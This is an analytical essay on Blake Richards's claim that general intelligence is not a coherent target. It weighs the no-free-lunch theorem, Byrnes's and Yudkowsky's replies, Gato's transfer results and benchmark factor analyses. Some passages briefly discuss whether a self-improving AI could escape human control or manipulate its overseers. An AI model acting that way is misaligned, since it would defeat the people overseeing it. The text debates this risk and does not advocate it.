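# Blake Richards's argument that general intelligence is not a coherent target

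## What Richards claims and what he concedes

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, argued in a June 2022 podcast interview that no AI will ever be good at everything, and that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is therefore not a coherent concept. He took this as a reason to doubt that AI will escape human control by building ever better versions of itself.

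In its loosest usage, AGI means an AI with broad ability across tasks. People dispute how broad that ability must be, and much of the disagreement over Richards's argument depends on which breadth someone has in mind at a given moment.

Richards fully agrees that an AI can do whatever a human brain can do, Steven Byrnes (2022) reports in *Response to Blake Richards*. Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AI and disagrees with Richards about AGI. Richards studies how brains might learn in something like the way artificial neural networks do. Those networks mostly learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how much each connection contributed to it. Brains cannot run that procedure as engineers write it, and Byrnes explains that Richards has theorised about how the cortex might get a similar result by other means. *Blake Richards*, a short profile in The Transmitter,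 credits him with leading the formulation of a "deep-learning framework" for neuroscience in 2019, a proposal to study neural circuits through their objectives, learning rules and architecture.

Michaël Trazzi interviewed Richards for his podcast, The Inside View. In Trazzi (2022), *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, he explains that he wanted the conversation because people who worry about AI should talk to researchers outside their own circle, learn which arguments those researchers accept, and find the points that might change their minds. He also warns commenters that the answers are intuitions from a podcast. The same caution applies to Trazzi's own summary, since "not a coherent concept" is his wording for Richards's view, and Richards was more careful on the air.

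### Three meanings of "general"

Richards uses the word in three senses within a few sentences and judges each differently. The labels that follow are not his.

Universal generality, the strongest kind, means beating any rival at every logically possible task, including tasks that nobody would ever set. Useful generality means that one system does well at everything people might want from AI. Richards's examples range from protein folding and traffic management to a chat about a grandmother's latest visit. Human-level generality requires only a range of abilities as wide as a person's. An AI could have human-level generality without useful generality, because people want AI to work out how proteins fold, and nobody can do that in their head.

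### The argument

Laid out in order, the reasoning of the 2022 interview goes like this:

1. No learning algorithm outperforms all others on all tasks. Richards takes this from the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result about performance across all possible tasks, and concludes that an AI "literally good at anything" cannot exist. He credits the objection to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.
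2. The tasks people care about are a much smaller set, but even there a system has to "place its bets". In machine-learning terms the bets are inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some predictions to others where the data do not decide. Bets that pay off on one kind of problem may lose on another.
3. Training results favour specialists. Language models showed impressive transfer (improvement on one task that comes from training on another) as long as the new task also involved language. Richards had seen no convincing case of transfer to just anything, and he read the results for Gato, a DeepMind system that learned many kinds of task at once, the same way. He also expected architectures that suit a particular kind of problem to keep beating those that do not.
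4. So there will be several good systems, perhaps one for scientific discovery, one for robotics and one for conversation, and no single system that does it all.
5. So a runaway AI is unlikely. An AI that excels at writing AI code may produce a successor that is better still at writing code, but the successor will not be smarter "across the board". Nor would such a programmer be particularly good at manipulating the people who are trying to control it.

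Only the claim about all possible tasks rests on a proof. Richards says he suspects that betting is necessary. His point about transfer is his interpretation of the experimental results available in mid-2022, and he predicts that several systems will divide the labour.

That forecast also combines two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that no system will do everything anybcould hope to do with AI, which would be true even if one system could do all of it except manage traffic. The stronger claim is that science, robotics and conversation will each need their own system. Richards's conclusion about runaway AI depends on the stronger claim, because an AI that was good at nearly everything, including programming and persuasion, would be just as worrying if it lacked a skill or two.

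### The concessions

Richards points out that the theorem concerns every possible task, including "some really bizarre stuff" for which nobody needs an AI. For the tasks people do care about, he says there is no mathematical proof. He has an intuition, which he suspects LeCun shares, that a system could be good at "a remarkably wide range of things" without covering everything. Trazzi overstates Richards's position when he summarises it as holding that true generality would be impossible even if one looked only at economically valuable tasks. Richards predicted that such a system would never come, but he did not claim that it was impossible.

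Richards goes further and concedes that an intelligence as general as a person is possible, since he calls humans a proof of concept. He adds that something "even more general than humans to some extent" may also be possible. So in 2022 he objected to the name "AGI" but did not deny that AGI could exist in the weakest sense of the term.

Richards makes two further concessions that matter for the later steps. First, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, he observes that society is good at both art and science because it can call on different specialists for each, and that an AI could in principle do the same. He leaves open how far the result should be called an AGI, but if specialists that call on one another can cover the whole range, it matters less that no single specialist can. Second, he accepts that AI will help to build AI. He could imagine a coding system that produces other systems with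 other talents, and he thought people could keep getting better at making AI with AI's help. He denied only that this would become a runaway process.

Richards also said that if systems grew larger, with no change to their architecture or how people feed them data, and nobody could find "weird behaviors" in them however hard they tried, he would probably consider that scale might be enough. Trazzi presents this as evidence that could change Richards's mind about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. But the quotation is about whether scale is enough, and someone could concede that it is and still doubt that AI will escape control.

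### The second objection to the term

Richards said in the interview that he had two concerns with the term AGI, one of which was LeCun's. The episode's outline suggests that the other was that no threshold separates AGI from other AI.

This is a different complaint, and it fits the view that abilities widen gradually, from a chess program to a language model to something with a person's range, so any point at which people start saying "AGI" is arbitrary. If that is right, it is a good reason to distrust talk of the day AGI arrives, but a poor reason to think the word has no application, since many useful words lack sharp boundaries. Byrnes accepts that there is no sharp line between ordinary AI systems and what he calls AGI, but replies that some possible systems would clearly be AGI.

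The two objections are also in tension. If AGI is impossible, no system can get closer to it, but if it is a matter of degree, systems can have more or less of it, and one can ask how much they will have in five years. To hold both objections, one has to apply the impossibility claim to universal generality and the missing-threshold claim to the human range. But then the proof in step 1 doesn't discredit the kind of AGI that comes in degrees.

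### The 2023 account

Richards returned to the subject in November 2023, in an interview with Jon Krohn on the Super Data Science Podcast, *Universal Principles of Intelligence (Across Humans and Machines)* (2023). This time he began by defining intelligence as the ability to adhere to a norm, a standard of what is and isn't desired that somebody or something supplies. Since there are many norms, he argued, there are many kinds of intelligence, and no single definition covers them all. Evolution gave people norms about safety, food and raising a family, and other people add social norms, such as doing what a colleague has asked. He described the field of artificial intelligence as the attempt to build systems that can adhere to the sorts of norms that people can.

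Measuring intelligence therefore requires a metric that stands for some norm. For recognising pictures, the share that a system labels correctly is a good metric. AGI has no metric of its own, and on this point Richards says he doesn't "actually believe in artificial general intelligence, per se". One can, however, apply a huge collection of metrics, and the more of them a system improves on, the closer one might be willing to say it has come to "something like" AGI. Similarly, one might call a person generally intelligent if they do well in a university entrance exam and can also write an essay that the public likes.

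If system A scores at least as well as system B on every test and better on some, A ranks higher whatever positive weights one gives the tests. If A wins on some tests and B on others, the ranking depends on the weights, and the scores don't determine the weights. Richards is therefore right that no single scale ranks every system. But in many pairs of systems, one is plainly more capable than the other. Improvement "across the board", which he accepts as a sign of progress, is an example.

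In the 2023 interview, Richards mostly repeats his 2022 claim about the concept of general intelligence, but he supports it with a better argument. The new argument is about measurement and doesn't need the no-free-lunch theorem. It would hold even if one machine came top in every test anyone could devise, so it puts no limit on what a machine can do.

Richards seems to have changed his forecast between 2022 and 2023. In 2022 he allowed that an AI with a person's range was possible, but predicted separate systems for separate domains. In 2023 he expected systems that can recognise images, write poetry and do much else, and that will be "broadly good at most of the things" on which people test one another. His reasons were that models had kept improving over wide sets of metrics, and that so much depends on data and scale, of which he expected no shortage. The two forecasts do not strictly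 contradict each other, since "most" is not "everything" and people do not test one another on tasks such as protein folding. But he now expected what he had earlier only granted was possible, and that is hard to reconcile with his prediction of one system for science and another for conversation.

The shift has limits. Richards thought language models would need something like episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own life, before they could match people over as wide a range of tasks. He also kept robotics separate, as in the 2022 division. He argued that designing a good limb takes slow engineering that adding data and scale can't speed up, so he expected physical work to need people for a long time.

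Later in the same conversation, Richards reads out a passage by the novelist Robert Heinlein that lists things every human being should be able to do, from changing a diaper to programming a computer, and concludes that specialization is for insects. He says he likes it because what makes people intelligent agents "really is our generality". He has just said that he does not believe in general intelligence, but the two remarks are consistent if generality means that one agent can meet many different norms, not that it has a large amount of some single quantity. On that reading, however, "AGI" has an intelligible meaning, a machine that can meet as many norms as a person can, and Richards has already said that he expects something close to it, at least where the work is not physical. The 2023 account therefore rules out a single measure of general intelligence, but not AGI as a target.

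### Since 2023

No public remark by Richards on the concept of AGI from 2024 to 2026 has been found. The nearest is his contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), where he writes that any intelligent system, whether a brain or a large language model, must follow certain general principles of intelligence, just as birds and airplanes must both contend with lift and friction. The counterparts of lift and friction are control, representation and credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a system, or which of its earlier actions, caused a success or a failure. This can be consistent with the 2022 position, though it may look like a retreat from it. Principles shared by all intelligent systems don't settle how much a single system can do, just as no single aircraft is best at every job even though all aircraft obey the same aerodynamics.

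His other recent work is less directly related to this argument. Google Research's page *Blake Richards* lists papers from 2025 and 2026 on topics such as the energy use of brains and AI, learning in neural circuits, and what happens inside language models during training. In September 2026 he won an award of up to $2.5 million for a project on individual minds (Grabina 2026, *Blake Richards wins Schmidt Sciences Polymaths Award*). Its models would place each person somewhere in a "vast space of human cognition" instead of asking whether they have depression. This resembles his complaint that the term AGI uses one label for many dimensions, though Richards does not draw the comparison himself. He forecast separate systems for separate domains in 2022, and has since neither repeated nor expressly withdrawn that forecast.

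## What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

The first step of Richards's argument relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, which has several versions. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved one for supervised learning, in which an algorithm sees inputs with their correct labels and then predicts the labels of inputs it has not seen. An unknown rule, called the target function, determines the correct label of each input. The theorem states that any two algorithms have the same average error rate on unseen inputs when the average is taken over every possible target function, with each function weighted equally. With yes/no labels, that average is one half, the same as random guessing.

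Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, testing each method on examples held back from training and keeping the one that does best. Under Wolpert's even average over all possible problems, "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one that does worst, is just as good.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three inputs, each labeled yes or no, which makes eight possible target functions. A learner sees the first two labels and predicts the third. One learner copies the second label, and another predicts its opposite.

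| Labels of the three inputs | Copying | Opposite | Even weights | Uneven weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong | 12.5% | 45% |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | right | 12.5% | 1.67% |
| yes, no, yes | wrong | right | 12.5% | 1.67% |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong | 12.5% | 1.67% |
| no, yes, yes | right | wrong | 12.5% | 1.67% |
| no, yes, no | wrong | right | 12.5% | 1.67% |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right | 12.5% | 1.67% |
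| no, no, no | right | wrong | 12.5% | 45% |

If all eight functions are weighted equally, copying is right on four of them, and so is doing the opposite. A cleverer learner would do no better, because any two labels it has seen fit exactly two functions, one with yes in third place and one with no. Any prediction is therefore right for only one of the two.

In the last column, the two constant functions get 45% each and the other six share the remaining 10%. The learners are the same as before, but copying is now right about 93% of the time and its opposite about 7%.

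Whether uneven weights favour copying depends on which patterns get more weight. If yes-no-yes and no-yes-no had the 45% each, the opposite rule would be right 93% of the time. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, makes this point against people who dismiss his theorems because real problems are not evenly distributed. Knowing that the distribution is uneven is not enough to choose an algorithm, since performance depends on how well the algorithm is "aligned" with the problems it meets. Wolpert also says that the even average is a tool for comparing algorithms and that the theorems are not an argument for it.

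Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, argue that using an even average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, though it can look like a neutral choice for someone who knows nothing. In the example, an even average makes the three labels behave like three tosses of a fair coin, so the first two contain no information about the third.

Wolpert and Macready proved a companion theorem in 1997 for search, where an algorithm tries one input after another to find the highest or lowest value of a function. According to Sewell's *No Free Lunch Theorems*, the theorem applies when the space is finite, the algorithm never tries the same point twice, and performance is averaged over all possible functions. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, report that it also holds for a smaller set of equally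 likely functions, but only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling any function's values among the inputs always gives another function in the set. A set of smooth functions fails this condition because shuffling their values can make them jagged. Igel and Toussaint think the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it either.

### What this does for Richards's first step

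The theorem rules out universal generality, since a learner that beat every rival at every task would also have a better average. One version gives the same conclusion without averaging. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner has some task at which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly.

Richards also said that a true jack of all trades would be mediocre at everything. This holds for a learner that spreads its ability evenly over all logically possible tasks. In the example, a coin-tosser is right half the time on every function. The copying rule has the same average, but it is always right on four functions and always wrong on the other four. If every task that people care about is among the first four, the copying rule is perfect on all of them. A broad system may therefore excel across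 the useful tasks without violating the theorem, because those tasks are not an even sample of all tasks.

Richards grants this. When a reader commenting on Byrnes's reply objected that Richards had overlooked it, Byrnes answered that Richards had not.

The theorem does support part of the next step, the claim that a system has to "place its bets". Sterkenburg and Grünwald take the theorem's valid lesson to be that any learner that works from data alone must have an inductive bias. Copying the last label and predicting its opposite are two such biases. A learner without any bias would have no reason to prefer either answer.

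But Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that contains the assumptions for the task, so one algorithm can work with different biases on different problems. Somebody still has to choose the model, and a machine that made the choice would need a bias of its own. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program can make this choice with relatively little data. If it picks the best of 100 million candidate models by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples, then with 99% probability the winner's error rate on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test. The calculation assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, and even the best candidate will perform badly if none of them suits the task.

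### Two meanings of "general"

A better reply to Richards is that the theorem rules out "AGI" only in a sense that few people use. Byrnes, in *Response to Blake Richards*, distinguishes "general as in not specific" from "general as in universal". Boston can have nice weather in general, in the first sense, even if it sometimes rains there, whereas a general proof of a theorem must cover every case. Byrnes uses the first sense for the "G" in AGI.

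Published definitions mostly support him. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) lists popular definitions of AGI to criticise them, and LeCun is one of its four authors. Six of the seven entries refer to human abilities or to economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues reject four of these as inconsistent, one as impossible to assess and one as out of reach for a system with finite resources. They use the theorem to argue against definitions that claim "true generality".

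The clearest candidate on their list comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, including every environment a computer could simulate. Even this definition does not require averaging performance evenly across environments. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, explains that if one treats tasks as programs, an even distribution over them is impossible, and theorists use weightings based on algorithmic probability, which give shorter programs more weight. Legg and Hutter work in this tradition, in which one can define agents that are general in theory, though with weaker guarantees than one might like. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that no machine with finite resources could do well in so many environments, which may be true,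 but that objection is about the resources a machine would need.

Byrnes's distinction refutes Richards's claim that a proof makes AGI incoherent, but it does less to weaken his forecast that one system is unlikely to do everything useful. Defining "general" as "not specific" leaves open how wide a range of abilities a system needs, and Richards already accepted that a machine could have a range as wide as a person's.

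### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a similar argument less cautiously in 2017. He wrote that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence and that the no-free-lunch theorem establishes this as a fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could become dangerous by improving itself, answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

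Yudkowsky answers by comparing methods for predicting coin tosses. The narrowest method always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession is broader. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. It can learn any fixed bias, and on the 73% coin it does about as well as the narrow method after a couple of hundred tosses. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads-tails-tails, where Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads. The broadest method is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the sequence and gives shorter programs more weight.

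Each method on this scale handles more of the kinds of sequence that the real world produces than the one below it, and none does much worse than predicting 50-50 on truly random tosses. So "more general" has a clear meaning even though no method is universal. Yudkowsky adds that humans solve a much more general problem than octopuses do, and that this is why people can walk on the Moon.

This is a sufficient answer to Chollet's 2017 claim. It is less decisive against Richards, because the coin example makes breadth seem to require little sacrifice. Laplace's rule makes some poor early guesses because of its breadth, and Yudkowsky allows that these could matter if the first tosses were important enough. Solomonoff induction, on the other hand, requires far more computation than any real computer can provide. The coin example doesn't show how much performance or computation a system would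 have to sacrifice for breadth across protein folding, traffic and conversation.

Chollet had moved closer to Richards's position by 2019. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes Chollet as saying that the tasks relevant to our universe don't fit the even distribution the theorem assumes. Chollet now described general intelligence as a spectrum, and human abilities as general only "in a limited sense".

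### Why real data favour simple answers

Goldblum and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data, to describe how useful tasks may differ from an even sample of all possible tasks. A very short program can produce a million labels that alternate between yes and no. A million random labels almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. An average that gives every target function equal weight is therefore almost entirely an average over noise.

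Real datasets are far from noise. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on a range of them and could then compress the labels well below the size that random labels would need. They also turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays into an image, with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on the images. Convolutional networks are designed for pictures and assume that neighbouring pixels belong together. That assumption was false here, but the networks still predicted well. A mathematical bound on their error, based only on the simplicity of what they had learned, came close to their actual error rates.

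Language models showed the same bias. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and the bias was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings produced simple repeating sequences much more often than complicated ones.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems have no direct relevance to building models and should play no part in debates about which biases to build in. Wolpert would disagree, since he has objected that earlier arguments from simplicity merely assume a particular distribution of problems. He is right that some assumption is unavoidable, but Goldblum and colleagues support theirs with measurements. Nobody can prove that future data will have patterns like today's, but this doubt, which goes back to David Hume, applies as much to a system that specializes in protein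 folding as to an AGI.

In practice, the theorem means that a learner's success always depends on how well its biases match its tasks, but it gives no reason to expect that each useful task needs a different bias. The experiments show one kind of network learning many tasks separately, so they don't test whether a single system will perform them all, which is what Richards doubts. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that transformers, the design behind most language models, can fail on simple problems with a recursive structure because they use a limited amount of computation on each input.

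Richards would need a different theorem, one about useful tasks. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, dismisses the existing theorems as uninteresting but asks whether a stronger limit might hold. It imagines scoring AIs on social, spatial and scientific intelligence and multiplying the scores to get their power. Suppose that the profiles (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most lopsided system is the most powerful. This result depends on the invented assumption of equal effort, and the post's author still thinks general intelligence is possible. But the example shows the sort of premise from which Richards's pessimism would follow.

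### LeCun against Hassabis

The ambiguity in "general" led to a public quarrel in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, whom Richards had credited with the no-free-lunch objection, attacked the concept on a podcast. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is "simply an illusion". For example, he said "We suck" at chess because people lack the memory to search through enough moves.

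Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the theorem applies in practice, since any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he said that a general architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and today's large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

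Goldfeder and colleagues replied in defense of LeCun's position in February 2026. They deny confusing the two ideas and say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, limited time, memory and attention mean it can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

LeCun is right that brains have built-in biases. In a 2019 thought experiment, which Yampolskiy quotes, LeCun imagines cutting the optic nerve and reconnecting its million or so fibres in a random order. He is sure that the visual cortex would never learn to see as well as before, even if this happened in infancy, because it is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the picture. But a person need not be as specialised as one part of their brain. Yudkowsky made this point about bodies in an earlier reply to Chollet for MIRI, arguing that the motor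 cortex might never master an octopus's arms, but people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

The "tiny sliver" argument is weaker because it counts all possible problems equally, as the theorem does. With only 20 yes/no features, there are about a million possible inputs, and the number of possible target functions has more than 300,000 digits. Almost all of those functions are patternless tables of a million entries, which people can't learn but also have no reason to learn.

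Hassabis drew the right distinction but defended it badly. Being able to compute any function is different from being able to learn it from a few examples. In the three-input example, unlimited time and memory would not help a learner find the third label under even weights. More data would help only by revealing that label, which would leave nothing to predict. His remark about chess is more relevant, because inventing games, sciences and aircraft is evidence of breadth in the ordinary sense.

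The two men disagree more about terminology than about what minds can do. Both accept that finite systems specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues propose the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can adapt to outdo humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They refuse to call this general, though it is broader than human-level generality.

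## Whether one system could do everything useful

In the 2022 interview, Richards predicted that no single system would ever handle protein folding, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also hold a conversation about your grandmother's latest visit. This forecast has to rest on evidence about real systems, because the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't limit how well one system can do the tasks people care about.

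His evidence was the limited transfer that researchers had found between domains, and he cited DeepMind's May 2022 report on Gato.

### What the Gato experiment found

Gato is a network that uses the same weights to play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind trained it on examples from about 600 tasks. Much of the data came from agents that had each mastered a single task, and Gato learned to imitate them.

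To measure transfer, the researchers held back all the data for four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, an assembly job for a simulated robot arm, collecting apples in a 3D world, and the Atari game Boxing. They compared four versions of a smaller Gato. One had trained on all the remaining data, one only on data from the same domain as the held-back task, and one only on images and text, while the fourth had no prior training. The researchers gave each version a limited number of demonstrations of the new task before scoring it.

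On the pole and assembly tasks, the version trained on everything did best, and the version trained on data from the same domain came second. Training on images and text alone did not help with the pole task and made assembly worse. On the apple task, same-domain training already brought the score close to the maximum, so other data could add little. On Boxing, the version with no earlier training beat the others, perhaps because the game looks so unlike the rest of the data.

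Richards took the paper to show "better transfer effects if you train in domain" than if you train across all tasks. A commenter on Trazzi's summary of the interview looked up the graph and replied that training on everything almost always beat training in the relevant domain alone, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from the graph. The commenter's reading is closer to the published results than Richards's, which the pole and assembly tasks contradict.

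Richards is right in one sense, as the same reader granted. The broad version had the in-domain data plus everything else. If a developer can use only a fixed number of examples, relevant ones will usually help more than irrelevant ones. This bears on how to choose training data, but it doesn't show that one system can't cover many domains.

Gato does little to support the other side either. One machine-learning practitioner compared it to a cloud drive that holds all the specialist agents and a script for choosing which one to run. A large enough network can use a separate part for each domain and learn nothing that the domains share. Such a drive would still be enough for Richards's forecast, because it could do all four of his tasks if it held a good program for each. It would fail only on a task that none of its programs could do.

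### Performing a task and getting it done

Byrnes's main reply is about jobs of that kind. In *Response to Blake Richards*, he suspects that Richards pictures an AI that performs the tasks it was trained on, like a fancier version of GPT or of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Byrnes has in mind an AI that can work out how to get a task done. If asked to fold a protein, it would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it would read papers and textbooks and try to invent it.

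He rewrites Richards's list to match, so that it covers *building a system for* protein folding, *building a system for* managing traffic, and so on. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Folding proteins, directing traffic and producing chemicals have no obvious skill in common.
2. Working out what kind of system would do each job, and then building it, takes much the same skill every time. Byrnes suggests asking any successful startup founder to list everything they have had to figure out.
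3. Some people have a great deal of this skill, so a brain can produce it.
4. An AI can do whatever a brain can do, as Richards agrees.
5. One AI could therefore get all of Richards's tasks done, even if no single network can perform them all.

Byrnes illustrates the second and third steps with John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and computer science. He asks whether the young von Neumann could build a first-rate system for predicting how proteins fold if he had the whole scientific literature, a computing cluster and 30 years. He then asks whether von Neumann could build a robot traffic guard if he had a robotics lab and money for technicians instead, or set up a factory for new materials if he had money for land and staff. Byrnes answers each time that he doesn't know, but maybe.

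The example shows only that the idea is plausible. Von Neumann was about as far from average as anyone has been, so an AI with merely human-level generality might not manage what he could. Doing the three projects one after another would also take him 90 years, and two of them involve hiring people who know things he doesn't. Byrnes responds to the time problem by saying that an AI could copy itself and might think 100 times faster than a person.

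Byrnes expects little transfer between folding proteins and directing traffic, so evidence of weak transfer between such tasks doesn't count against his view. Richards would instead need evidence that skill at designing one system is little help in designing another, and the Gato experiment didn't test that.

AI agents can now do the first half of what Byrnes describes, which is to find a specialist tool and use it. In 2024, researchers at Stanford had a team of agents based on GPT-4o design small antibody fragments against new variants of the coronavirus. The agents chose AlphaFold and two other protein programs, combined them into a procedure and used it to design 92 candidates, with a human researcher giving high-level feedback. In laboratory tests, two of these bound better to recent variants. A language model that knows little about the shape of a protein can evidently still do protein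 work, though these agents did not have to invent the tools they used.

There is less evidence about building tools from nothing. MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR, lets an AI work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). The AI does a lot of building independently in this test, but it has an existing program to copy, whereas to invent AlphaFold it would also have had to work out what to build.

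### A society of specialists

Richards left open whether a group of specialists that call on one another, as people in a society do, would count as an AGI. Byrnes would "absolutely 100%" call it one. He sees the standard case of AGI as a system that calls on other AIs as needed and builds new ones when the existing ones fall short. He compares it to all of human research and development, including every laboratory and journal.

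Some of this disagreement is about what counts as one system. Suppose a company sells an assistant that passes protein questions to AlphaFold and traffic questions to a traffic model. Its customers get everything on Richards's list from one place, and it hardly matters whether the engineers count one system or five. Richards's forecast would then be true of the individual models but not of the assistant as a whole.

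How the collection of specialists handles a new job is a question of fact, not wording. A fixed set can do only the work people have prepared it for. If people have to find each gap and build the missing specialist, the result is much as Richards predicted. But if the system can detect and fill gaps itself, Byrnes is right about what matters to him, whatever the system is called.

The comparison with society also supports Byrnes more than Richards. A painter and a chemist differ mostly in what they have learned. Their brains have the same general design, and either might have learned the other's trade. Richards expected a deeper specialisation, in which different problems need networks of different design, and human society has no example of that.

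Another commenter on the interview argued that humans specialise because their brains are limited. An AI with only enough capacity to become an expert in one of two fields could, with twice the capacity, become an expert in both. Time is also a major reason people specialise, since each person has to learn a trade from the beginning, whereas an AI can copy what another AI has learned. But extra capacity costs money, and it may not help if learning one task makes a network worse at another.

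The writer Kevin Kelly went further in *Wired*, arguing that a mind that does everything can never match specialised agents because every design involves trade-offs. A blog post in reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, points out that many of the trade-offs in human thinking come from biology. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, brains use a lot of energy, and neurons much smaller than ours would fire at random. Where two styles of thinking do conflict, an AI might switch between them as needed. The post also notes that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, which is hard to explain if being good at one thing generally makes a person worse at others.

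### Whether abilities rise together in AI

Epoch AI looked for the same pattern in AI models by comparing how different benchmarks, or standard tests, rank the same models. A correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order, and a correlation of 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation between two tests was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for tests of different kinds.

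Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also measures how much of the variation in test scores a single number per model would account for. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses the same method, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) uses a closely related one. Krakauer also cites an earlier analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac.

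| Analysis | Data | Variation that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

The usual figure for human intelligence tests is 40–60%. The percentages depend on which models and tests are included, so they don't show that AI models are more general than people.

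They don't show strong transfer either. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, which is enough to make scores on any two tests correlate if the models span several years. Krakauer adds that the models train on overlapping text and that companies tune them for well-known benchmarks. In his data, the common factor also weakened over time. It explained 92% of the variation in four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% once models that reason at length before answering had arrived. However, the later group has only four models, and with so few, the common factor has to explain at least a third of the variation even if the abilities are unrelated.

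Epoch AI's post on "Claudiness" describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on one underlying ability, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because developers pay for work on each. A second, borderline-significant factor in the post's data is a little evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of this factor, relatively good at long tasks on a computer and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was at the other end. This pattern seems to match what Anthropic had chosen to work on.

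If we live in the contingent world, Richards was right to doubt that skill would spread by itself from one domain to any other. But his forecast still wouldn't follow, because developers can put many separately trained abilities into one model. Epoch AI expects them to keep doing so for as long as they can pay for the data and computing power. Weak transfer makes a broad model expensive to build and probably leaves gaps at tasks that few customers ask for, but it doesn't require separate systems for science and conversation.

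Under that division, the forecast has already failed. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it had the best results yet on 19 varied benchmarks. The Pro version correctly answered 91.9% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, scored 95% on a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students and fixed 76.2% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Newer models have beaten all three scores. People chat with these same models, and Epoch AI describes the current field as dominated by models that "at least try to 'do it all'".

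Still, benchmarks can hide large gaps. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. The best models matched or beat a small group of human volunteers when the test came as text, but did much worse with pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.99 when text came with them, although the text contained no new information about the boxes. People did about equally well either way. None of the benchmarks in these analyses tests managing traffic or making new materials, so they can't show whether one system could do everything on Richards's list.

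### Where specialists still win

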